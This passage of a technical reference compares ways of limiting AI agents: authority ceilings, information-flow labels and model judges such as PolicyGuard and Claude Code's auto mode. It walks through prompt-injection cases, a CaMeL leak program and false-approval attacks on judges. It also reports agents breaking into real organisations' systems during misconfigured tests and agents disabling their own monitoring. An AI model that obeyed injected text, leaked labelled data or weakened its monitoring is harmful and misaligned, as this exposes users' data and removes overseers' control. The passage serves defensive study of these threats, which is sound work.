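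NOMOS's developers ran this comparison, and they could test only Progent's automatic version because its public code includes no handwritten policies. Across AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues found that Progent lost far less utility, falling from 79.4% to 76.3%, with GPT-4o writing the policies. With only 16 tasks, the 8.3-point difference in benign utility between Progent and NOMOS could also be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.2 to 25.0 points). The explanation for the failed bill payments is more secure than the percentages because it doesn't depend on the sample size. For a new payee, neither the request nor the policy document contained the account number, so someone with another source of information, such as the user, would have to confirm it.

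### A ceiling the agent cannot raise

If an agent's permissions can grow during a task, that growth needs a limit. Some companies also want agents to earn more authority through good performance. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows how to allow this under a fixed limit. When the user grants authority, the system records a ceiling, B, which contains every effect the grant could permit. The active authority, P, is the part of B that the agent can currently use. P can shrink at any time and grow when the agent meets stated conditions, but the system cuts any proposed increase back to its overlap with B.

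For the billing complaint, the ceiling might cover reading record 4417, drafting a reply and refunding that customer up to $200. The agent could start with permission only to read and draft, and gain the refund permission once the billing system confirms an overcharge. A $1,500 refund would require a new grant from the user, no matter what happened during the session.

The proof follows a chain of containment:

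```
actual effects  ⊆  requested effects  ⊆  active authority (P)  ⊆  ceiling (B)
```

The first link holds if an action never does more than the monitor's description of it. The monitor checks the second link before each action, and the third holds because the system removes anything in P that exceeds B. If every protected action also passes through the monitor and the agent can't alter the monitor, then every protected effect falls within a ceiling that the user issued. Each sub-agent must also receive only authority that its parent has and its subtask requires, so that an agent can't gain authority by passing work to another.

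The guarantee covers the ceiling on an agent's authority, but not necessarily the smaller authority active at a given time. If an agent can unlock the refund permission by passing a test it runs itself, an attacker who controls the agent can do the same. Starting with less authority still reduces accidents. A tighter guarantee against attackers requires evidence the agent can't produce, such as an independent audit or a person's signature.

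Most of the checks are mechanical. Software can compare the requested effects with P, subtract from a budget and verify that a sub-agent's permissions fit within its parent's. It can also suspend a grant after a change the user didn't anticipate, such as a new tool or a move from testing to deployment. But checking permissions can't show whether an action serves the user's goal. A draft that wrongly rejects customer 4417's complaint uses the same permissions as one that accepts it, so only something that understands the complaint and the reply can tell which is right. Zhang and Zhang leave this judgement to a "semantic oracle", which they do not build. Their proof doesn't depend on the oracle, so a wrong judgement may lead the agent to do the wrong thing, but only within the ceiling.

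They also give no general method for choosing the ceiling and have not tested the design on working agents. The theorem covers each effect separately, so, like an ordinary permission, it doesn't stop an agent from typing a confidential record into an email it is allowed to send.

### When the real permissions differ from the stated ones

The monitor can't reliably enforce a task's limits if its record of the agent's tools is out of date. In a counterexample from Zhang and Zhang, an agent may run tests but may not use the network. The harness loads a new network tool without updating the monitor, and the agent sets the test program to send its output to an outside server. The monitor allows the run because it receives only a request to run tests. Each further run sends out more data.

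A mismatch between the stated and real limits also contributed to a series of break-ins in 2026. Anthropic had given its Claude models hacking exercises that required breaking into another machine and retrieving a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, the models did have access, and they broke into the production systems of three real organisations. A later account from Anthropic covers four such incidents and reports that a search of other test records found none as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the misconfigured tests from a case at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

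The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often a released model would do this. They do show that describing a network restriction in the prompt didn't enforce it. A working block on outside connections would have kept the attacks inside the exercise, whatever the models believed about their surroundings. But Anthropic thought the restriction was in place, which is a warning to supporters of least privilege too. An operator has to test that a permission is absent before relying on its absence, for instance by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's own environment.

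## The case for labelling data and restricting where it may go

Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't stop it from copying a confidential record into an email it is allowed to send. The support agent needs read_record to investigate customer 4417's complaint and send_email to answer it, so its operator can't remove either tool. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of a company that must never send one customer's data to another. A sandbox can't easily enforce this rule because it controls which files and networks a program can reach, and the agent has good reasons to reach both customers.

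People who favour information-flow control attach the restriction to the data. They argue mainly that the same call on a file can be harmless at ten o'clock and leak data at eleven, depending on what has been written to the file in between. A list of permitted calls would allow both calls or block both. A rule about the order of calls, such as "no outside email after reading a record", does better, but it also blocks emails that have nothing to do with the record. Sistla and colleagues add that monitors based on event histories keep no lasting labels on files, so the rule's author has to reconstruct each flow over a fixed number of steps.

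### Levels, order and join

The mathematics goes back to Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Labels have an order, written ⊑, and a ⊑ b means that data labelled a may flow to a place labelled b. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that is at least as strict as both. They also have a meet, which is the highest label that is no stricter than either. A set of labels with this order, and with a join and a meet for every pair, is a lattice.

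In the simplest lattice, labels are ranked from lowest to highest. A sample policy for Tether uses Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret, and the join of two labels is the higher one, so Internal ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive. Microsoft's office software applies the same rule. In Microsoft's example, its assistant, Copilot, drafts a proposal from a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief, and the proposal is labelled Highly Confidential.

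A label can also list the people who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the join of two such labels as the overlap of the lists, because only someone entitled to read both sources should read a text derived from them. Suppose the support agent uses the customer's record and an internal note about the dispute:

```
record 4417      {customer 4417, support, billing}
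internal note    {support, billing, legal}
reply from both  {support, billing}
```

The agent may email the customer an answer based on the record alone. The cruder email predicate from the start of this reference would have blocked that email because the customer is outside the company. Once the reply includes the note, the customer is no longer on the list of permitted recipients, and the monitor blocks the email.

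Secrecy is only half of the problem, since the complaint itself may contain an injected instruction. A separate integrity scale records how far the source of the data is trusted. It runs from Trusted up to Untrusted, because a single untrusted ingredient makes the whole mixture untrusted. A full label is then a pair, and the join works on each part separately:

```
(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted)
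```

The first label could belong to the customer's record and the second to a web page. Neither is stricter overall, and text derived from both takes the stricter value on each scale.

Costa and colleagues pair the scales with two rules. Under the integrity rule, a consequential action may run only if everything that influenced the call is trusted. Under the confidentiality rule, a message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. The confidentiality rule alone would still let an injection steer the agent, but not send data to people who aren't allowed to have it. If only the integrity rule applied, secrets could leave, but only when no untrusted text had influenced the decision, so the release was probably intended.

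### The same upload, allowed and then denied

Tether keeps a state with three parts, S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩. T is the context taint, the current label of everything the model has read. P is the agent's privilege level, either ordinary user or administrator. The label map σ gives the label of each file and network address. Tether's rules for reads and writes are the ones given earlier, in new symbols, and a third covers copying:

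```
read r:        T     ←  T ⊔ σ(r)
write r:       σ(r)  ←  σ(r) ⊔ T
copy s to d:   σ(d)  ←  σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)
```

Here loc(d) is a label attached to the destination folder. A write adds to the file's existing label, while a copy replaces it because none of the file's old contents remain. None of the three rules changes P. P changes only when the agent gains administrator rights, which the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested forbids once the agent has read anything sensitive or untrusted.

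In the earlier upload example, data/servers.csv holds the company's server inventory and is labelled Sensitive, while scratch/report.txt holds the status report and is labelled Public. One rule allows an upload only if σ(file) ⊑ Public.

1. The agent uploads report.txt to api.github.com. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer over the real file system, records the requests the command makes to the operating system, and holds the outgoing message at a proxy. The record shows that the program opened report.txt and contacted GitHub. The file is Public, so Tether releases the message.
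2. The agent copies servers.csv over report.txt. No rule forbids this and the default is to allow, so the copy goes ahead. The label of report.txt becomes Sensitive. T is still Public, because the contents went from file to file without passing through the model.
3. The agent repeats the first command, character for character. Tether infers the same upload as before, but report.txt is now Sensitive, so it drops the message.

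Adding intermediate files doesn't help an attacker, because the label follows every copy. The agent can still send a separate public file to GitHub, even after it has copied the inventory.

Tether has to run a command before checking it because the text of a shell command may not show its effects. For example, a line that starts a Python script doesn't show which files the script will open. The operating system records which files a program read and wrote, but not which bytes went where. So if a script reads a.txt and then writes b.txt, Tether treats b.txt as containing data from a.txt.

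Sistla and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that, under their test policy, data labelled Secret never reaches a host outside the local network, however many steps the agent takes. The proof covers the actions that Tether infers, so it holds only if the tracing is correct. Early versions missed hard links, which give one file a second name, and the researchers fixed such gaps after attacking their own system.

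### The toxic-flow rule

Tether's upload rule ignores the reason for the upload. FORGE's main example also takes into account whether untrusted text had a part in it. FORGE already records which events may depend on which others, so Palumbo and colleagues can define both labels as Datalog rules over that record:

```
Tainted(x)    :-  UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)    :-  DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

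HasSecret(x)  :-  SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x)  :-  DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).

Deny(a)       :-  ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first line marks an event as tainted if it brought in untrusted text. The second is recursive and marks anything that depends on a tainted event. The HasSecret rules do the same for sensitive data. The last line blocks a message if it carries both marks and is addressed to an outsider.

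Suppose a user asks for a summary of a vendor's document that contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document and an internal file, then tries to email the stranger. The email is tainted because it depends on the document, and it contains a secret because it depends on the internal file, so FORGE blocks it. If the agent first summarized both texts in a note and wrote the email from that, the engine would need one more round to reach the same result. A rule without recursion would have to fix the number of rounds in advance, and an attacker could get past it by adding another step.

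The rule applies only when both marks are present, so the agent can still do ordinary work. It may write to the vendor about the vendor's own document. It may also send a confidential contract to an outside lawyer if only the user's request and the contract led to the email. But the rule also doesn't apply if the model picks the wrong lawyer by mistake, because no untrusted text is involved. Costa and colleagues' confidentiality rule would catch that error, provided the contract's label lists its permitted readers.

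### Why language models strain the method

In ordinary code, a tracker can follow each value. If a program computes c = a + b, then c depends on a and b and on nothing else. A language model's output can't be traced to its inputs in this way. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which influence escapes a conventional tracker. A web page contains instructions for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, reworded so that no phrase of the original survives. A poisoned search result makes an agent call a different tool, although none of the result's text need appear in the call. A financial forecast enters an agent's memory and appears in a report three days later, after the labels from the first session are gone.

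Costa and colleagues' basic design therefore falls back on the safe assumption that every input mattered, and gives each model response the join of the labels on all the messages the model received. A join never lowers a label, so the context can only become more restricted. Under their two rules, the support agent runs into trouble quickly:

| What the agent has read | Context label | Refund allowed? | Outside email allowed? |
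|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | (Public, Trusted) | Yes | Yes |
| The customer's complaint | (Public, Untrusted) | No | No, if it counts as consequential |
| Record 4417 | (Sensitive, Untrusted) | No | No |

After two reads, the agent can't do either of the things the company most wants from it. Researchers call this over-tainting, and it can also happen by accident. When an agent searches a whole disk for a phrase, the search program opens every file, including secret ones, and prints a few matching lines. Tether can't determine which files contributed to the output, so it treats all of them as read and blocks the agent's later actions. Such searches caused 17 of the 74 false alarms in tests by Sistla and colleagues, who regard the problem as a basic limit of watching system calls.

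In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026), a consultant, describes inventing a company acquisition, discussing it with Copilot in a conversation marked Highly Confidential, and asking for a Word report. The report was also labelled Highly Confidential, although it contained only made-up demonstration data. The label reflected where the text came from, and Copilot had not assessed the contents separately.

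### Hiding data from the model that plans

A system can keep the context's label low by keeping data with stricter labels out of the context. Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES that does this. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Anything else stays visible. Individual fields can carry their own labels, so the model might see an email's date while the body stays hidden. When the model passes a variable to a tool, FIDES substitutes the real contents and checks their label before the call runs.

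Suppose a user wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague on Slack. FIDES can handle the request in three calls:

```
read_emails(number=3)                                →  #emails
query_llm(prompt="Summarise these", input=#emails)   →  #summary
send_message(to=colleague, message=#summary)
```

The second call goes to a quarantined model, which can read the emails but has no tools. The planning model never reads the emails, so their text can't affect its choice of tool or recipient. An injected instruction could still spoil the summary, but it couldn't change who receives it.

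This works when the steps don't depend on what the data contains. If the user asks the agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, the planner has to know what the tasks are. It can open the variable, which raises the context's label, or ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as yes or no. FIDES adds the answer's type to the label, and a policy can allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer because it carries only one bit of information. An attacker who controls the complaint could make the quarantined model answer "yes" to "Does the customer report a double charge?" The attacker couldn't use that answer to supply a bank account number, but could use it to trigger a refund if the system issues one on a "yes" alone.

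CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, fixes the plan before the system reads any untrusted data. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them. Each value carries notes, called capabilities, on where it came from and who may receive it, and the interpreter checks them before each tool call. Text in the complaint can change the value of a variable, but it can't add a line to the program. But the program also can't take a step that nobody foresaw, so a request to "do what my manager's email asks" poses the same problem as it did for Conseca.

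Zhou and colleagues let the agent extend its plan as it runs. In their system, the model writes a Haskell program, and a type checker rejects the program before it runs if it breaks the policy. The program can read a search result and then call the model again to write the next part, which the checker tests against the same policy or a stricter one. For an agent that compiles bibliographies, only a function that fetches entries from an approved database can create a value of the type "trusted entry", and only such values can go into the output file. The agent can sort and filter these entries but can't add made-up ones.

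### Tracking influence more narrowly

Another remedy is to estimate which messages influenced a response instead of assuming that all of them did. Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and others that identifies those messages and generates the response again from them alone. The new response can safely take a lower label because the model didn't receive the other messages. How much this helps depends on the task, since a reply that needs both the complaint and the record still inherits both labels.

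Cai and colleagues estimate after the fact whether a source influenced a tool call. Their auditor, NeuroTaint, checks whether the call's contents resemble an earlier source in meaning. If they don't, it replaces the source with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have made the call. It also carries labels across sessions along with the agent's stored memories.

On 400 scenarios that the researchers built, NeuroTaint reached an F1 score of 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of real flows that the system found. The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because the researchers used it to detect flows, and Costa and colleagues designed it to prevent them. NeuroTaint analyses logs after the agent has finished, so it can explain a leak but can't stop one. A monitor that lowered labels based on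 estimates like NeuroTaint's would also lose its guarantee, because an attacker could look for wording that the similarity test misses.

### Copied secrets and inferred ones

Information can leak even when a monitor tracks every copy of the data. Suppose the support agent checks whether customer 4417 is behind on payments and sends one of two standard letters. Neither letter contains anything from the record, but anyone who knows both letters can tell from the one that arrives whether the customer is behind. Noninterference rules this out by requiring that changing a secret never changes anything an outsider can observe.

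Costa and colleagues aim for a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which requires that secret values have no effect on public outputs along any given sequence of steps. It doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from the choice of sequence, so it permits the two letters. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would in practice bar an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret. A monitor that labels the whole context blocks both letters, but the leak can return if a yes-or-no exception keeps the context's label low.

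In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) criticise FIDES because it doesn't follow secrets through decisions that depend on data, and because its exception for small values is difficult to audit. When a "yes" gets through, a reviewer can't tell from that run whether it was the harmless release the designers intended or a real leak. Garby, Gordon and Sands accept that both choices are defensible, and note that Costa and colleagues switched the exception off in their own tests.

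They also found a leak in CaMeL, which does try to follow decisions. If a program sends an email only when an account balance is high, CaMeL notices that the decision used a secret and blocks the email. A slightly longer program gets around this:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold:   tmp  = False
if tmp:                   rich = False
if rich:                  send_email(outsider, "rich!")
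```

With a high balance, the third line sets tmp to False and CaMeL marks tmp as secret. The fourth line's assignment then doesn't run, so rich keeps its public label and its value of True, and the email goes out. With a low balance, the fourth line sets rich to False and no email goes out. The outsider therefore learns whether the balance is high or low. CaMeL labels only the assignments that run, so it misses the information revealed by the skipped one. Garby and colleagues trace the trick back to the early literature on information flow, including Denning's work.

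A one-bit leak matters a great deal if the secret is whether one person is in debt, but it may not matter if the secret is a file of ten thousand records. Small leaks can also add up. CaMeL's tracker runs inside a retry loop that the tracker doesn't cover, and each attempt reveals whether the policy blocked it. Garby and colleagues point out that someone who can retry freely can extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

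The programming language LLMbda attaches a label to every value and updates it at every step. A proof in Lean shows that secrets don't affect the probabilities of public results in any LLMbda program, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider learns from whether a program finishes. A program can also copy the conversation, read untrusted text in the copy and then discard the copy, so the designer can choose where to isolate data without building the whole agent around two models.

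Tether does not guarantee noninterference. Sistla and colleagues explain that it monitors one run at a time, whereas noninterference concerns what would have happened in other runs with different secrets.

### Who may lower a label

A useful agent sometimes has to release what its labels forbid. If the internal note records a $150 debt to customer 4417, the agent can tell the customer only after someone declassifies that figure. The matching step for integrity is to accept an untrusted value as trusted, which researchers often call endorsement. LLMbda has an explicit command for endorsement, and Garby and colleagues proved that using it leaves the secrecy guarantee intact.

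*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) limits where untrusted data can be used, even after it has been checked. For example, a coding agent may need to take the name of a broken file from a test log that an attacker could have written. The model proposes a file path, which stays untrusted until ordinary code has checked that it is a valid path within the project. The code then releases the path into one field of one call. The same log can't fill the field that records whether a manager has approved the change, even if it contains the word "approved". The check also considers what influenced the model, so a correctly spelled tool name still counts as untrusted if text in the log led the model to choose that tool.

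Code can check that a path is valid or that $150 matches the billing system. It can't determine from the labels whether the company wants to admit the overcharge, because the lattice specifies which flows are forbidden but not which of them deserve an exception. Someone with authority over the data has to decide that, case by case or in advance through a rule such as "customers may see confirmed refund amounts".

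Companies don't always reserve that decision for someone with authority. According to Microsoft's documentation from 2024, users could replace a label that a Copilot draft had inherited, and could remove it if their company hadn't made labels compulsory. This lets users correct an unwarranted label on a report like Kusenberg's, but it also lets an employee in a hurry remove a label that should stay.

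### Who applies the first label

All of these systems need initial labels to carry forward. Tether gets them from the operator's file patterns and takes the join when several patterns match. In the inventory example, every file that matches no pattern is Public, so the agent could upload a new secret file that the patterns missed. If the default were Secret, the agent's context would become secret the first time it opened an unlisted file, even one that should be public. FORGE takes as given which inputs are sensitive or untrusted. Sistla and colleagues set their labels from the description of each task and refined the rules over several rounds with a language model's help. For comparison, they mention that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux.

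Companies' files rarely start out with the right permissions and labels. John's *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026) reports that Copilot shows employees only files they already have permission to view, but that many can view far more than anyone intended, through forgotten links and sites shared with the whole company. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells monitoring for agents, told John that the firm had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had it. People used to miss such files because searching took too long, but an agent can keep searching without tiring. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control that would keep sensitive but unlabelled items out of one Copilot product's answers, with release estimated for January 2027.

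A correct label can also fail to restrict an agent. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) warns administrators that a file can be labelled Highly Confidential without any Copilot rule referring to that label. The label restricts Copilot only if it limits what users may do with the file, or if the company has written a separate data-loss-prevention rule that makes Copilot skip files with that label.

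In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails even though companies had labelled them correctly and had a rule excluding them. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February. Copilot Chat was picking up messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, while other folders appeared to be unaffected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

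The damage was probably limited, since John describes the messages as coming from users' own folders. The control that acted on the labels didn't cover every route to the data, so it failed to provide complete mediation. A simple test might have found the fault, as Office365ITPros points out, because sending a confidential email normally leaves a copy in Sent Items. A more refined lattice wouldn't have helped, and a mathematical proof about the rule wouldn't have found the fault. Microsoft's advisory gave the cause only as a "code issue", so customers couldn't tell whether the fault was new or had always been there.

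## The case for leaving the rule in words and having a model apply it

Scopes, compiled rules and labels all depend on someone choosing in advance which facts the software will check. Suppose the agent's reply to customer 4417 is accurate, goes to the right address and contains only data the customer may see, but suggests that the bereavement noted on the file explains a missed payment. Many people would call that careless, but nothing in the tool call or its labels shows the fault. A model given the draft and the rule "be careful with customer data" might catch it. People who favour a model judge therefore want to keep the rule as written and have the model apply it to each case as it arises.

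### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why written rules leave some cases undecided. In a 1958 essay and in *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discussed a ban on vehicles in a public park. The ban plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. General words have a core of settled cases and a fringe of cases that the word alone can't settle, a feature Hart called open texture.

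He traced it to two limits on rule writers. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park. When a child turns up with an electric toy car, someone has to weigh that quiet against the child's pleasure for the first time. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that purpose matters even in the core. He asked whether the ban would stop local people from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet few would think the rule was meant to exclude it.

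Whoever writes a compiled rule has to decide such cases in advance. If the software treats anything with a motor as a vehicle, it turns away the toy car, a mobility scooter and an ambulance, and lets in a horse and cart. An extra clause can correct each of these mistakes, but only after somebody has thought of the case.

### Deciding now or deciding later

Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* treats the choice as a question of timing. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, fixes what the law requires before anyone drives. A standard, such as a ban on excessive speed, leaves that to whoever judges the case afterwards. Precision costs effort once, when someone works out the number, while a standard costs effort every time someone applies it. If both gave equally good results, the comparison would come down to:

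```
the rule is cheaper when   F  <  n × (s − r)
```

Here F is the extra cost of drafting the rule, n is the number of times it will apply, s is the cost of applying the standard once, and r is the cost of applying the rule once. A company that issues 10,000 refunds a month should set a numeric rule. If it gets two requests a year about a dead customer's account, each with different family circumstances, a precise rule for them may never save enough to cover the cost of drafting it. The two approaches also differ in the quality of their results. A precise rule gives the wrong result in cases its author didn't foresee, while different people applying a standard may treat similar cases differently.

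Deciding whether something was "excessive" used to take a judge or a manager, and a language model can now do it in seconds. Those seconds can add up. *NOMOS* rebuilt one such model judge for comparison, and the judge added 74% to average running time. Revising the policy also becomes easier. Google Cloud advertises that compliance staff can write and change rules in plain English without anyone redeploying the agent. The main drawback of a standard like "excessive" is still that it can be applied inconsistently, and much of the evidence against model judges concerns this problem.

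### Google's two checks

Google offers a model judge called semantic governance policies, which was in preview in November 2026. A gateway intercepts each response from the agent's model. If the response proposes a tool call, the gateway sends the call to a policy engine, along with the conversation history and the company's rules for that agent. A language model in the engine checks the call against both the user's request and the rules. Google Cloud stresses that the engine evaluates the rules as written and doesn't translate them into a policy language. If the call fails either check, the engine replaces it with a denial and an explanation, which the agent can pass on to the user.

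Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. The agent can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its only rule is that, before the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at example.com, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge gives three verdicts:

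| Proposed call | Verdict | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Allow | The call fits the request and the rule |
| Email them to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account | Deny | The written rule |
| Delete the drafts in a Forecasts folder, as hidden text in a planning document instructed | Deny | The user didn't ask for it, and no policy allows deletions |

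An admission predicate on outside email could decide the second case if someone had labelled the results, whereas the judge can recognise them by reading them. The third verdict makes a better case for the judge, which blocked a deletion by comparing it with the request, even though nobody had written a rule about deletions. A task-specific scope would also have blocked it, but someone or something would have had to derive that scope first.

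The rule mentions urgency and seniority because the judge, unlike a Cedar engine, reads arguments that appeal to them. The judge also needs any facts the rule relies on. Google, for example, advises putting the earnings date in the agent's instructions. Google's engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses, so a company that uses streaming lacks complete mediation.

Google Cloud tells administrators that the judge does better with hard numbers than with words like "reasonable" or "expensive", and recommends limits such as 72 hours for a server or $50 for an account credit. Software could check those limits without a model, so this advice gives considerable support to the case for turning rules into code. With a judge, though, the company doesn't have to write code for each rule.

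### A checklist for each tool

A company may not have a list of rules to give the judge. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) starts from documents that developers write anyway, such as product requirements, technical designs and code. One model picks out the sentences that restrict the agent and sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable inputs and outputs. Another model checks the sorting. The result is a tree of rules, each linked to its source and to any examples in the documents. Software turns the tree into prompts for a judge, and a security engineer approves them, rejects them or asks for changes. In the human-resources version, the judge allows "Update my address on Workday" but blocks a message that contains an actual street address.

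Even with the rules left in words, the models missed many of them. The best model found 53.3% of the requirements that security engineers had identified in the human-resources documents, and only 19.4% of those for a security operations centre. With finished prompts, a GPT-4o judge classified between 68% and 73% of the test cases correctly. These models are now old, and each application had only 100 test inputs and 100 outputs. Kholkar and Ahuja present the judge as a first line of defence that passes doubtful cases to people, and the figures support little more than that.

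*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) has a judge model check an agent's tool calls against the original policy. Before deployment, a model writes a checklist for each tool that changes something, such as one that books or cancels a flight. Some items require an earlier lookup, and others concern the conversation, such as "the user explicitly confirmed after seeing the full summary". When the agent proposes a booking, the judge reads the conversation, the policy and the checklist, and marks each item as met or not met. If the agent never offered insurance, the judge blocks the booking and tells the agent to offer it and then ask for confirmation. The judge does not check calls that only read data.

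Kang and colleagues also prove that a guard can't make up for a missing conversation by examining the call more closely. Let A be the proposed call, H the history before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies, given both. If a guard sees only A and gives a compliance score between 0 and 1, its lowest possible average squared error is:

```
E[ p(1 − p) ]  +  E[ Var(p | A) ]
```

The first term is the uncertainty that remains for a guard that has the whole history. The second is the error added by seeing only the call. Suppose the agent sends identical booking calls, half after the customer said yes and half without asking. Then p is 1 for half the calls and 0 for the rest. A guard that sees only the call does best by scoring every call 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. A guard with the history could reduce that error to zero.

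The proof supports any guard that uses history, including Dogwood and FORGE, but a model has the advantage when that history is ordinary speech. FORGE's published airline policy detects a confirmation by matching phrases from a list, so it can miss a customer who says yes in an unexpected way. Kang and colleagues count 29 of the 43 airline requirements as dependent on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

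They tested the design on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. On the 50 airline tasks, the judge raised the share solved from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three agents also refused every request they should have refused. Compiled guards that saw only the call's arguments raised GPT 5.4's score but lowered the other two. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it gained 4 points instead of 12, so a separate judge seems to do more than remind the agent to check. The benefit may depend on the policy, because the gain in the retail and telecoms tests was only about one point.

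Two further tests each removed part of what the judge reads. A judge given the policy but not the conversation allowed no legitimate changes in 104 runs. When Kang and colleagues instead removed the policy and made the judge insist on every checklist item, the single-attempt success rate on tasks that required a change fell from 44.2% to 28.8%. The full text had let the judge recognise items that didn't apply to the case. This supports keeping the source sentence available even after summarising it.

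### Published error rates for a judge in daily use

Programmers now rely on a model judge in Claude Code. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which a classifier decides whether a command may run, so the user isn't asked each time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August.

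Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, and a classifier judges the rest. Its instructions list what to block, what to exempt and how to determine what the user authorised. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, and it reasons at length only about actions that fail this test.

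| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces interruptions to work but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be well above or below it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it may take "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user never mentioned. Agents make the same mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which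 agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

Results can be much worse when the cases are chosen to be hard. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, the risk of the environment and how far an action could reach. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Some of those never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the kinds of action it reviews. BestHub's account is second-hand, and another model made the initial judgements about which actions were excessive, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Still, the gap between 17% and 81% shows that an error rate from one workload is a poor guide to another.

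### Text the judge should not trust

Google warns customers that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them, and recommends a trial run in which the engine records its decisions without enforcing them. A trial run can reveal a badly worded rule, but it can't guarantee that the model will later give the same verdict on a case it decided correctly during the trial.

An attacker can influence the judge without relying on chance variation, because the judge reads the conversation and the attacker may have written part of it. In one of Google's examples, a company forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. The user types that a named vice-president has approved a $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation history now documents an approval. Anyone who can type to the agent could write that sentence. A Dogwood rule could require the approval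 to come from an approval tool, which the user can't fake by typing a message.

Kang and colleagues tried three false claims on the 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse. Without these claims, PolicyGuard handled all 24 tasks correctly in all four attempts. That number fell to 21 when the user falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, 23 when the user falsely claimed to have a verified identity, and 22 when the tool results contained a fake system note. The unguarded agent handled between 16 and 18. The judge clearly helped, but the wording of each false claim was fixed, and a real attacker could keep rewording a claim until one version worked.

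*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows what such persistence can achieve. It tested a prompt that told an assistant to verify identity and obtain consent before sharing anyone's private information. The assistant leaked at most 3.0% of the sensitive items under the attacks the prompt's designers had considered, but between 43.8% and 75.6% under three new attacks that contained no injected commands. The procedure was sound, but the assistant began it only when it recognised a request for information, and the attacker's wording influenced whether it recognised one.

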